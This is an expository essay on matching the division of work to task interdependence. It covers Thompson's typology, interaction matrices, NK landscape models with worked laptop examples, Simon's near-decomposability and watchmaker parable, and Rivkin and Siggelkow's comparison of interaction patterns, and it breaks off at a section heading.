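# Matching the division of work to the structure of interdependence

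## Interdependent tasks and how they are modelled

People usually divide large jobs. A manufacturer splits a product among engineering teams, and an AI agent may now hand parts of its task to other agents. The parts are seldom independent, because one team's choices change what another team should choose. Since the 1960s, researchers in organization theory, engineering and economics have studied what happens when the division of work matches these dependencies and when it doesn't. Much of their work uses a small set of terms, a square table and one simulation model.

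Suppose a firm designing a laptop must choose the screen size, battery capacity, processor speed and strength of the cooling fan. It gives the screen and processor to a performance team, and the battery and fan to a power team. The performance team picks a fast processor. The power team had chosen a small, quiet fan to suit a slow processor, and now has to reconsider. The power team's choices also affect the performance team, because a fast processor is of little use with a weak battery or a fan that cannot cool it.

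The link between processor and fan is a *dependency*: the best choice in one task or decision changes with the choice made in another. Dependencies have a direction. A large screen calls for a bigger battery, but the battery may not directly affect which screen is best. A *partition* assigns each of the firm's decisions to exactly one team, and a *module* is a group of decisions that one team handles together. Some writers reserve "module" for groups that really do belong together. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, use it for any grouping, good or bad, which is more convenient because it lets us say that a firm has drawn its modules wrongly. An *interface* is what the team handling one module must know or assume about another, such as how much heat the processor gives off. A *cut dependency* is a dependency between decisions in different modules.

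The partition determines which dependencies between tasks become dependencies between people. If one engineer chose both the processor and the fan, the two choices would still depend on each other, but no coordination between people would be needed. *Organization design* (2012) distinguishes interdependence between tasks from interdependence between the agents who do them, and adds that even interdependent agents need not always exchange information. For example, if the firm fixes a heat limit before work starts, each team can work to that limit without consulting the other.

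Real projects are larger, and their engineers discover many of the links only by accident. Ethiraj and Levinthal retell the case of Intel's Itanium chip, which had a team of as many as 500 people. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first combined them, in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later the engineers looked for slow signals and sped them up with slight design changes. Many of those changes upset the timing of signals elsewhere on the chip, so the engineers of other modules had to redo their work.

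### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

The usual classification of such links still comes from *Organizations in Action* (1967), by the organization theorist James D. Thompson. In *pooled* interdependence, the units work separately and the organization adds up their results, as with two sales offices in different countries. In *sequential* interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input, as on an assembly line. In *reciprocal* interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the other, as is roughly the case for the people choosing the processor and the fan.

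Thompson also distinguished three kinds of coordination, standardization, plan and mutual adjustment, which *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) lists beside the kinds of interdependence. The sales offices need common rules, the stations on the line need a schedule, and the processor and fan engineers need to keep talking. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) describes the classic account, in which managers put the most strongly linked subtasks into a single job, whose holder could sort them out alone, and coordinated the weaker links between jobs. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's remedies for links that the departments fail to contain: organizations use committees for sequential links and task forces or project groups for reciprocal ones.

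The scheme ranks the three kinds by how much coordination they require but doesn't measure the differences, so it gives no way to work out whether cutting three sequential links is worse than cutting one reciprocal link. Pooled interdependence fits awkwardly with the definition of a dependency given above. The two sales offices are affected by each other's results, but neither office's best choice depends on what the other does.

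### Reading an interaction matrix

An *interaction matrix* records interdependence in more detail. It is also called an influence matrix or, in engineering, a design structure matrix. The matrix is a square table with the same elements down the side and across the top. A mark in row *i*, column *j* means that element *j* affects element *i*. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) give the example of a car whose engine power affects the best design of its brakes, so the mark goes in the brake row and the engine column. Every element affects itself, so the diagonal is always full.

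For the laptop the matrix might look like this:

| | Screen | Battery | Processor | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | x | | x | |
| **Battery** | x | x | | |
| **Processor** | | x | x | x |
| **Fan** | | | x | x |

The processor row shows that the choice of processor depends on the battery and the fan. The processor column shows that the processor affects the fan and the screen, since a large screen is sluggish with a slow processor. A reciprocal link, such as the one between processor and fan, appears as two marks placed symmetrically about the diagonal, while a one-way link appears as a single mark. Reinstaller (2011) explains in *The Modularity of Technology and Organisations* that if the rows follow the order in which people do the tasks, marks below the diagonal show effects on later tasks, and marks above it show feedback, where a later task disturbs an earlier one.

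There are five dependencies off the diagonal. The firm's partition, with screen and processor in one team and battery and fan in the other, cuts four of them, leaving only the processor's effect on the screen inside a team. Giving one team the screen and battery and the other the processor and fan keeps the teams the same size but cuts only two dependencies, the processor's effect on the screen and the battery's effect on the processor. No division of these four decisions between two teams cuts fewer than two, so some coordination between the teams is unavoidable.

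Counting the marks in a matrix does not distinguish weak links from strong ones. This matters because many systems are near-decomposable, with strong links within groups and weak ones between them. Counting by eye also soon becomes impractical as matrices grow. The published engineering matrices that Rivkin and Siggelkow collected range from 13 elements, for a car's brake system, to 111, for a jet engine.

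### The NK model

The matrix shows where the dependencies are, but not what a firm loses by ignoring them. To study that loss, researchers mostly use the *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed to study interacting genes. Daniel Levinthal introduced it to organizational research in 1997 with *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*.

A firm in the model faces *N* decisions, each with two options, written 0 and 1. A configuration *d* is a full set of choices, so there are 2^N configurations. Each decision makes a contribution to the result, and the contribution depends on the decision itself and on *K* others. For every combination of those *K* + 1 choices, the computer draws a number at random from the uniform distribution U[0,1], in which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The payoff is the average contribution:

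P(d) = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

where each Cᵢ depends on dᵢ and on the *K* decisions that affect decision *i*.

A decision that depends on three others needs 2⁴ = 16 random numbers, and one that depends on four others needs 32. The interaction matrix specifies which decisions affect each contribution. In the standard version, every row has exactly *K* marks off the diagonal, though many studies let the number vary by row.

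A case with *N* = 3 is small enough to do by hand. Csaszar (2018), in *A note on how NK landscapes work*, uses a portable computer with a screen, a battery and a processor, which is the laptop above without its fan. The screen's contribution depends on the processor, the battery's on the screen, and the processor's on the battery, so *K* = 1. Each part needs four numbers, twelve in all. The twelve used here are invented for illustration:

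| Screen | Battery | Processor | Screen's contribution | Battery's contribution | Processor's contribution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | weak | slow | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.63** |
| small | weak | fast | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| small | strong | slow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| small | strong | fast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| large | weak | slow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
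| large | weak | fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| large | strong | slow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| large | strong | fast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.77** |

The payoff in the bottom row is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.77. The screen contributes 0.9 whenever it is large and the processor is fast, regardless of the battery, so this value appears in two rows. Each of the other eleven contribution values also appears in two rows.

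A *local peak* is a configuration that no single change of one decision improves. The large, strong, fast laptop is a local peak because changing the screen lowers the payoff to 0.47, changing the battery lowers it to 0.43, and changing the processor lowers it to 0.57. It is also the *global peak*, the best of the eight configurations. The small, weak, slow laptop is another local peak, with a payoff of 0.63 compared with 0.30, 0.53 and 0.50 for its three neighbours. Each of the remaining six has at least one better neighbour.

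### Searching one change at a time

With three decisions, a firm could try all eight laptop configurations. With thirty, there are more than a billion, so the firms in these models search locally. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's basic version, a firm starts from a random configuration, looks at one that differs from it in a single decision, moves there if the payoff is higher, and repeats until no single change would raise the payoff. The firm has then reached a local peak, which may or may not have a high payoff.

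In the laptop table, a firm that always moves to its best neighbour reaches the global peak from four of the eight starting points and the lower peak from the other four. Levinthal's 1997 article emphasises that where there are several peaks, a firm's form at founding has a lasting effect, because it influences which peak the firm finds. Considering changes to two parts at once does not always help. From the small, weak, slow laptop, every two-part change also makes the laptop worse, so the firm has to replace all three parts at once to reach 0.77.

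The number of peaks depends heavily on *K*. At *K* = 0, each decision has a best option regardless of the rest, so there is one peak, and a firm can reach it by improving the decisions one by one. At *K* = *N* − 1, the maximum, every contribution depends on every decision, so changing any one decision replaces all the contributions with new random numbers. A configuration's payoff is then independent of its neighbours' payoffs. The chance that it is higher than those of all *N* neighbours is 1/(*N* + 1), so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(*N* + 1). For *N* = 12 this is about 315, and Rivkin and Siggelkow counted an average of 315.1 in their simulations.

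### Judging by the unit's score or by the whole

So far, one decision maker has considered the payoff of the whole laptop. A partition can instead give the screen and battery to a display team and the processor to a processor team, with each team judging a change by the contributions of its own parts.

The teams start with the best laptop, which has a large screen, a strong battery and a fast processor. The fast processor contributes 0.6, but with a strong battery a slow one would contribute 0.7, so the processor team switches. This lowers the contribution of the screen, which is the display team's concern, from 0.9 to 0.2, and the laptop's payoff falls from 0.77 to 0.57. The display team cannot make up the loss. Its screen and battery now contribute 1.0 in total, and switching to a small screen would reduce that to 0.9, while switching to a weak battery would reduce it to 0.5. The processor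 team also has no reason to change, since the fast processor would lower its own score. Both teams therefore stop at a payoff below both local peaks, even though switching back to the fast processor would be enough to restore the best laptop.

The arithmetic is general. When a unit changes one of its decisions, the payoff of the whole changes by

(change in the unit's own contributions + change in other units' contributions) / N

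Here that is (0.1 − 0.7) / 3 = −0.2. The second term can be nonzero only if the partition cuts a dependency. If it cuts none, any change that improves a unit's score also improves the whole, and the units can safely ignore one another. Otherwise, a unit may do harm without noticing.

Both simulation studies above build this in. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, each module tries flipping one of its decisions at random and keeps the change if the module's own average rises, even if the whole system does worse. Rivkin and Siggelkow illustrate the alternative with a firm of four decisions and two managers. Manager A scores only decisions 1 and 2, manager B scores only decisions 3 and 4, and each assumes the other's decisions won't change. In the decentralized firm, both managers implement their preferred choices. In the hierarchical firm, they send proposals to a chief executive. If the firm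 is at 0000 and A proposes 10 while B proposes 01, the chief executive compares 0000, 1000, 0001 and 1001 by the payoff of the whole firm and picks the best.

The chief executive's method prevents the processor team's mistake, but vetoing every loss also blocks the temporary losses that can lead a firm off a poor peak. Rivkin and Siggelkow find that the decentralized firm does better in some conditions.

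### A device for reasoning

A payoff of 0.57 is an average of random draws, and none of these numbers measures a real firm. Some of the model's assumptions are also extreme. Each decision has two options and equal weight in the total, and changing one decision completely redraws the contribution of every decision that depends on it. Rivkin and Siggelkow call that last assumption extreme. In a real laptop, by contrast, a slightly faster processor makes the fan only slightly less adequate.

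*Pseudo-NK*, a working paper that proposes a replacement for the model, goes further and finds severe shortcomings in its use outside biology. Arend (2022) wants the model to complement more traditional research methods, not replace them. That seems right. A researcher using the model can hold the dependencies fixed, change only the partition, and run the same simulated firm a thousand times, which no field study can do. This can show that a mechanism is possible and how it works, but evidence from actual firms is needed to establish whether it matters much in practice.

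The researcher also has a complete and correct interaction matrix, which managers lack. Raveendran and colleagues observe that people in present-day organizations often do not fully know how their tasks depend on each other before the work starts, and that they change the division of tasks as they go.

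## Near-decomposability and separate work on weakly linked groups

Any split of the four laptop decisions between two teams cuts at least two dependencies. The harm depends partly on how strong those dependencies are, and the best-known argument on that point comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he proposed that complex systems usually take the form of hierarchies, meaning systems made of subsystems that contain smaller subsystems in turn, whether or not anyone is in charge of them. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to a reprint, credits the paper with combining ideas of complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability.

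Simon interweaves two claims, neither of which implies the other. The first is that complex systems arise faster when they are built from stable subassemblies. The second is that when the links between groups are weak, an observer can treat each group separately in the short run.

### The two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, the watchmakers Hora and Tempus make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers' phone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current assembly. He completes 111 assemblies for each watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself.

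Suppose the probability *p* of a call while either man is adding a part is 0.01. An attempt by Tempus then succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. An attempt by Hora succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about nine in ten. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, and gets there by multiplying three ratios:

(1/111) × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 4,000

Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption and Hora about five, which gives the 20. Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. (The product is nearer 3,600, which Simon rounds up.)

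An exact calculation gives about half his figure. Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the probability that a part goes on without a call. An attempt at *n* parts lasts (1 − q^n)/p additions on average and succeeds with probability q^n. Dividing one by the other gives the expected number of additions per completed assembly:

(q^−n − 1)/p

For Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, this is about 2.3 million. For Hora, with *n* = 10, it is 10.57 per assembly, or about 1,170 for all 111 assemblies. Tempus's figure is about 2,000 times Hora's total.

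The difference arises because Simon calculated the factor of 20 from interrupted attempts but applied it to every attempt. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten additions rather than five. Hora's average attempt therefore takes 9.6 additions, so Tempus's average attempt is about 10.5 times as long, not 20.

Simon warns against taking the estimate seriously, and a factor of two hardly matters here compared with the interruption rate. If *p* is 0.001, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because he makes 1,000 additions and Hora makes 1,110. The two break even at roughly one call per 5,000 parts. Stable subassemblies therefore help when people are likely to lose unfinished work, but otherwise add a little work.

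Simon also infers that the time needed to build a system rises with its number of levels, and so with the logarithm of its number of parts. That holds only if the assemblies on each level form at the same time, as molecules might. Hora works alone, so he would have to complete the 1,111 assemblies for a watch of 10,000 parts one after another.

Both watchmakers already know how the parts fit together. For problems where nobody knows the answer, Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500, or fifty per dial. The saving is so large because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the others, so a partition that treats each dial as its own module cuts no dependencies.

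### Rooms with thick walls

Simon's claim about weak links concerns nearly decomposable systems, where the links between groups are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, thick walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. In his illustrative matrix, the strength of heat exchange is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, and 1 or 2 between cubicles in different rooms.

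Simon states that each group in a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in aggregate. Once the temperature has evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

The mathematics comes from Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, sets out their result for systems that change by the rule

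x(t+1) = x(t)Q, where Q = Q* + εC

Here x(t) lists the state of every element at step *t*, and Q holds the weights with which the elements affect one another. Q* is block-diagonal, with one square block on the diagonal for each group and zeros elsewhere. C adds the links between groups, with corrections that keep each row of Q summing to 1, and the small number ε sets the strength of those links.

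The theorem has two parts. First, if ε is small enough, the system's short-run behavior is as close as desired to what it would be if Q were Q*. Second, even after the links between groups have had time to act, the elements of each group keep approximately the same proportions to one another as they would without those links.

A building with four cubicles is small enough to work through. A1 and A2 share one room, and B1 and B2 share another. At each step a cubicle exchanges 0.4 with its neighbour in the same room and 0.01 with each cubicle in the other room, so it keeps a weight of 0.58 on its own temperature:

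| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Here ε is 0.02, the total weight that crosses from one room to the other. Each block of Q* has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. C has −1 on the diagonal, 0 for the neighbour in the same room and ½ for each cubicle in the other room.

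The difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at each step to 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18 of its size. The difference between the rooms' averages shrinks only to 0.58 + 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.96 of its size, so it takes about 17 steps to halve. With some invented starting temperatures, the building develops like this:

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
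| 3 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 44.6 |

If no heat passed between the rooms, room A would settle at 70 degrees and room B at 20. That forecast is off by about three degrees after three steps, but eventually by 25 degrees, because all four cubicles settle at 45.

The weak links determine the end state because exchange inside a room only moves heat between its two cubicles and leaves the room's total unchanged. The strong links soon bring the cubicles to the same temperature. After that, only the links of 0.01 can change the room's temperature, and they keep acting at every step. Weakening them delays the end state but does not change it. With links of 0.005, the difference between the rooms takes 34 steps to halve, and the final temperature is still 45.

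The long-run summary is exact in this example. A1 and A2 each receive 0.01 of B1 and 0.01 of B2, so B1 and B2 affect them only through their sum. Room A's new average is therefore always 0.98 times its old average plus 0.02 times room B's.

If teams behaved like these rooms, the members of each team would need to talk constantly, while the teams could exchange summaries less often. Simon thinks organizations already look roughly like this. Most people in an organization communicate mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and associates, so departmental boundaries act much like the walls. An exception he gives from economics is consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy.

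### The size of the error

Courtois used the theorem to study computers in which many jobs queue for processors and memory. A grouping passes his test if every element has much more of its weight inside its own group than outside it. For the four cubicles, the figures are 0.98 inside and 0.02 outside. He also reports an extension by Albert Ando and Franklin Fisher to groups with strong effects in one direction, provided that the feedback is weak. Many cases of Thompson's sequential interdependence have this form. For example, a production line depends heavily on the product's designers but may send little back to them.

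Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the accuracy of the approximation to the maximum coupling between groups (ε), the groups' conditioning, and their indecomposability. Conditioning is how much a small change in a group's numbers alters the answer. Indecomposability matters because a group that almost falls into two settles slowly, and may not have settled by the time the links to other groups take effect. Truffet (2016), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, gives the error as O(ε), or at most proportional to ε when ε is small. Courtois also derived a procedure for estimates in ε², and others have since reached higher powers.

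Even so, small mistakes about weak links can cause large mistakes about the long run. Suppose a firm estimates that a job moving between two groups of machines leaves group A with probability 0.001 per step and group B with probability 0.002. The firm would then expect the job to spend two-thirds of its time in A. If the true probability of leaving A is 0.002, the estimate was off by only 0.001, yet the job spends just half its time there. A firm that knows its weak links only roughly may therefore predict next week well but be badly wrong about next year. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, encountered this kind of sensitivity when they tried to bound, with little computation, the share of time that a system spends in each group. Their bounds were generally loose.

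### Weak links and the speed of evolution

Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that none of Simon's examples supports both of his claims. The safe example involves a search, but the dials are independent. The watchmaker example involves no search. The building has weak links between groups, but no temperature counts as better than another, so the example gives no reason to expect faster improvement.

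Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, argues that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under mutation or crossover and natural selection. He offers this as the reason all multicelled organisms seem to have that structure. The usual explanation for the faster gain is that a mutation in one module does little damage elsewhere.

Speakers at the conference of ISHPSSB (2001), a society for the history, philosophy and social study of biology, reported simulations in which selection tied even apparently unrelated elements together across the whole organism. They concluded that the intuition behind Simon's claim may be misleading. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004) find in *The Value and Costs of Modularity* that, in a model of problem-solving, finer modules speed up the search but usually lock it into worse solutions.

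### When weakly linked groups still determine each other's best state

Watson and Pollack also object to the assumption that modules with few links between them hardly matter to each other. Their example has four genes in two pairs, and each gene is either off (0) or on (1). A gene's chance of being on at the next step equals the share of its incoming links that come from genes now on. It has links of weight 4 from itself and from its partner, and links of weight 1 from each gene in the other pair, so eight-tenths of the weight stays within the pair. The stability of a pair is the probability that neither of its genes changes:

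| First pair | Stability if the second pair is 00 | Stability if the second pair is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 1 |

The most stable state of the first pair depends on the second pair, even though the links between the pairs are weaker. It is always either 00 or 11, never 01 or 10. Watson and Pollack write *C* for the number of states a module can be in, here four, and *C*′ for the number that are best in at least one context, here two. If *C*′ is 1, the module is *separable*, like a dial on the clicking safe. If *C*′ equals *C*, looking at the module alone can't rule out any of its states. They call the cases in between *modular interdependency*.

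They adapt the safe to show how much difference this makes. Suppose each dial clicks at two settings, only one of which is correct. The burglar can find all the clicking settings in at most 1,000 tries, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to try. That is more work than the 500 tries for the original faulty safe, but still trivial compared with 100^10. If a project has this structure, each team can discard most of its options alone, but the teams must choose together among those that remain.

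Teams can get stuck if each commits to one good option too early. Watson and Pollack describe a scoring rule where 0000 and 1111 score 12 points and 0011 scores 8. Changing any one digit of 0011 lowers the score to 6, so 0011 is a local peak, and reaching 12 without first losing points requires changing a whole pair at once. In larger systems with the same pattern, search by mutation can take time that grows exponentially with the number of genes. Recombination that swaps whole, already adapted modules between lineages can be much faster, taking polynomial time under certain assumptions, including a diverse enough population.

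This is consistent with the Simon–Ando theorem, which describes how a system changes over time, not which state is best. The example also doesn't establish how much a mismatch matters. If the links inside each pair had weight 49 instead of 4, the first pair's best state would still follow the second's, but a mismatch would lower that pair's stability only from 1 to 0.96. Under the scoring rule, by contrast, agreement between the pairs is worth 4 points, as much as agreement inside both pairs combined. A manager who knows that two teams have few links between them still needs to know how much depends on those links.

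### Hierarchy in the system or in the description

Simon accepts that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but thinks they are common in nature. He explains this with the watchmaker argument, that hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. He also raises the possibility that people notice and understand hierarchical systems and overlook the rest. He does not try to settle whether the world is hierarchical or only appears so, but he thinks the former is at least half the truth.

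Social systems give concrete examples of this worry. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon's paper, notes that labour unions and business lobbies play a significant part in democratic politics but are not contained within the state. One lobby group may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy, so it doesn't belong inside either. *The architecture of complexity*, a commentary that shares its title with Simon's paper, makes a similar point about cross-cutting connections and says Simon hoped they would matter less than the links that fit the hierarchy.

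Part of the objection is testable. Someone who wrongly grouped A1 with B1, and A2 with B2, would find that only 0.59 of each cubicle's weight stayed within its group and 0.41 went outside it, so the grouping would fail Courtois's test. Once the links have been measured, then, an observer can't make just any grouping look nearly decomposable.

The harder problem is deciding which links to measure. If researchers record who reports to whom but not who phones whom, their matrix may look nearly decomposable even if the organization isn't. Simon proposed finding social groups by recording who talks to whom, which at least doesn't start from the official chart. But people may talk often without affecting each other's decisions, and one person's choices may change what another should do even if they never speak.

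## Why the pattern of interactions matters as well as their number

Two projects with the same number of dependencies can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which decisions the dependencies connect. Most NK studies of organizations have ignored this by placing the dependencies at random. Rivkin and Siggelkow compared ten patterns taken from research on networks, firms and product designs.

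They kept *N* at 12 and gave every pattern the same number of off-diagonal dependencies, 12*K* (for the power-law pattern, only on average). They then generated 200 landscapes for each pattern and counted the local peaks. They also placed a firm on every configuration and let it improve one decision at a time until it could go no further. At *K* = 2, with 24 dependencies, the results were:

| Pattern | Where the dependencies lie | Average number of local peaks | Firms reaching the global peak |
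|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | A few decisions affect all the others | 3.4 | 56.4% |
| Hierarchical | Decisions have a rank order, and the top few affect everything below them | 4.9 | 42.2% |
| Power law | A few decisions affect many others, and most affect few or none | 10.5 | 35.1% |
| Random | Each decision depends on *K* others, picked at random | 10.7 | 29.4% |
| Preferential attachment | Decisions that already affect many others are likelier to gain more effects | 12.8 | 27.5% |
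| Small-world | As in the local pattern, but with some dependencies moved to random places | 10.9 to 14.0 | – |
| Local | Decisions lie on a ring, and each depends on its nearest neighbours | 14.0 | 24.2% |
| Block-diagonal | Decisions form groups, with every possible dependency inside a group and none between groups | 14.9 | 28.9% |
| Diagonal | Decisions have a rank order, and each may affect any below it, at random | 20.1 | 19.8% |
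| Dependent | A few decisions depend on all the others | 129.0 | 3.3% |

These figures come from the authors' manuscript. Rahmandad's *Interdependence, complementarity, and ruggedness of performance landscapes* reprints the peak counts from the journal version, which are slightly different, at 11.7 for the random pattern and 133.3 for the dependent one.

Adding dependencies raises the number of peaks in every pattern, but the pattern can matter more. A centralized matrix with 72 dependencies averages 32 peaks, while a dependent matrix with only 12 dependencies averages 55.

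### Decisions that affect no others, and decisions that no others affect

The same number of dependencies can produce very different numbers of peaks. Suppose a laptop has twelve parts, and the only dependencies are that the size of the case affects each of the other eleven. Once the firm has chosen the case, each remaining part has one best option, so there can be at most two peaks, one for each size of case. If instead the only dependencies are that the other eleven parts each affect the fan, Rivkin and Siggelkow find that the landscape has 58 peaks on average.

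The firm could pick the better option for each part if there were no fan, but every switch also replaces the fan's contribution with a new random number. If the fan works very well in some configuration, almost any switch makes it work worse, often by more than the switched part gains. The firm is then on a local peak, even if it has the inferior option for several parts. Such lucky fits can occur anywhere among the 4,096 configurations. They matter less if the landscape is already rugged. When the simulated firm starts with a chain of dependencies that produces 9 peaks, making one decision depend on all the others raises the number only to 39.

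The full matrices in the table work the same way. In the centralized matrix at *K* = 2, two decisions affect everything, a third affects only those two, and the other nine affect nothing. Once the firm has fixed the two influential decisions, each of the other ten has one best option, so there are at most four peaks. Rivkin and Siggelkow put the maximum at eight because they also count the third decision as one the firm must fix first. The dependent matrix is the centralized matrix with rows and columns swapped, so two of its decisions depend on everything and nine depend on nothing. Rivkin and Siggelkow's electronic companion to the article includes two sample landscapes at *K* = 1. The centralized one has 2 peaks and the dependent one has 35.

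To test this explanation, Rivkin and Siggelkow generated 50 landscapes at *K* = 3 for each of nine patterns, leaving out the small-world one. They then fitted an equation to the number of peaks:

peaks = 27.4 − 4.0 × (decisions that affect no others) + 19.8 × (decisions that no others affect)

It explains 89.3% of the variance. The paper draws from it the rule of thumb that a firm needs little exploration when a few core decisions affect many peripheral ones, and more when many independent decisions affect a few sensitive ones.

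The 89.3% makes the equation look more generally useful than it is. At *K* = 3, the dependent pattern averages 177 peaks, while the other eight average between 6 and 44. That gap accounts for about 95% of the variation among the nine averages, so almost any equation that singled out the dependent pattern would fit well. The equation predicts −4.6 peaks for the centralized matrix, which has eight decisions that affect no others, but the simulated average is 6.2. It predicts 27.4 for both the local and the block-diagonal patterns, because every decision in them affects others and depends on others, but the simulated averages are 27.5 and 33.6.

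*An analysis of NK landscapes* (Buzas and Dinitz, 2014) offers an explanation for such differences. Buzas and Dinitz derive the expected number of peaks for any interaction matrix as 2^N times the probability that a randomly chosen configuration has a higher payoff than all *N* of its neighbours. They also show that if every decision affects exactly *K* others and depends on exactly *K*, the total variance due to interactions is always the same. An arrangement in which more pairs of decisions interact therefore has weaker interactions on average, and it produces fewer peaks.

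At *N* = 12 and *K* = 2, the block-diagonal matrix has 12 pairs of decisions that influence the same contribution. The local matrix has 24 such pairs, and a random one has about 29 on average. The average number of peaks falls as the number of pairs rises, from 14.9 for the block-diagonal matrix to 14.0 for the local matrix and 10.7 for random matrices.

Real projects need not resemble any of the ten patterns, so Rivkin and Siggelkow ran the same simulation on two published engineering matrices. The matrix for a car's brake system, with 13 elements, produced 61.2 peaks on average, compared with 53.0 for a random pattern. The matrix for the development of a Kodak cartridge, with 14 tasks, produced 57.6, compared with 53.3. The real differences are probably somewhat larger, because Rivkin and Siggelkow gave the random patterns more dependencies by rounding *K* up, from 3.8 to 4 and from 2.5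 to 3.

Even so, excesses of 15% and 8% are small compared with the 38-fold difference between the centralized and dependent patterns. The brake system contains both kinds of decision, since the size of the piston's front affects seven of the other twelve elements and the booster's maximum stroke affects none. Two matrices are too few to show what is typical, but neither is close to the extremes.

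### Counting the peaks of independent blocks

Managers would most like a block-diagonal pattern, because a partition that follows the blocks cuts no dependencies. But this pattern has more peaks than the random one, and a short calculation shows why.

A block of *n* decisions that all affect one another has 2^n/(n + 1) expected peaks, like a whole landscape with every possible dependency. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) uses the same fact to derive the properties of block landscapes. Changing a decision affects only its own block, so a configuration is a peak of the whole exactly when every block is at one of its own peaks. The number of peaks is therefore the product of the numbers in the blocks. Because the blocks' random draws are independent, the expected numbers multiply too. With blocks of n = K + 1 decisions, this gives

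expected peaks = (2^n/(n + 1))^(12/n)

| *K* | Blocks | Expected peaks in each block | Expected peaks overall | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | six blocks of two | 1.33 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | four blocks of three | 2 | 16 | 14.9 |
| 3 | three blocks of four | 3.2 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| 5 | two blocks of six | 9.14 | 83.6 | 82.9 |

(*K* = 4 would need blocks of five, which do not divide twelve evenly.) The largest relative gap, at *K* = 2, is probably sampling error, since the count in the journal version is 16.5.

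A firm that knows the blocks can ignore most of these peaks. At *K* = 2, each block has eight configurations. The firm can try all eight in one block while leaving the rest of the project alone, keep the best, and go on to the next block. After 32 trials it is certain to have found the global peak, without examining all 4,096 configurations of the project. Four teams could do this at the same time, with eight trials each. The saving in trials grows quickly with the size of the project. A project with 120 decisions in blocks of three would have about a trillion peaks, but 320 trials would find the best configuration.

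By this measure, the centralized pattern is slightly harder than the block-diagonal one, although it has far fewer peaks. For each of the four settings of the two influential decisions, the firm needs one baseline trial and one more for each of the other ten decisions, or 44 trials in all. The dependent pattern allows no comparable shortcut, because two of its contributions take a new random value in each of the 4,096 configurations.

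The number of peaks thus measures difficulty mainly for someone who improves one decision at a time without using the pattern. Buzas and Dinitz also warn that it is an imperfect measure. A landscape that is flat except for a single high point has only one peak, but the firm can find it only by guessing. Thomson and Przewozniczek object in *Subfunction Structure Matters* that researchers usually map a problem's peaks without using what they know about which variables interact.

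### Wider search and independent managers

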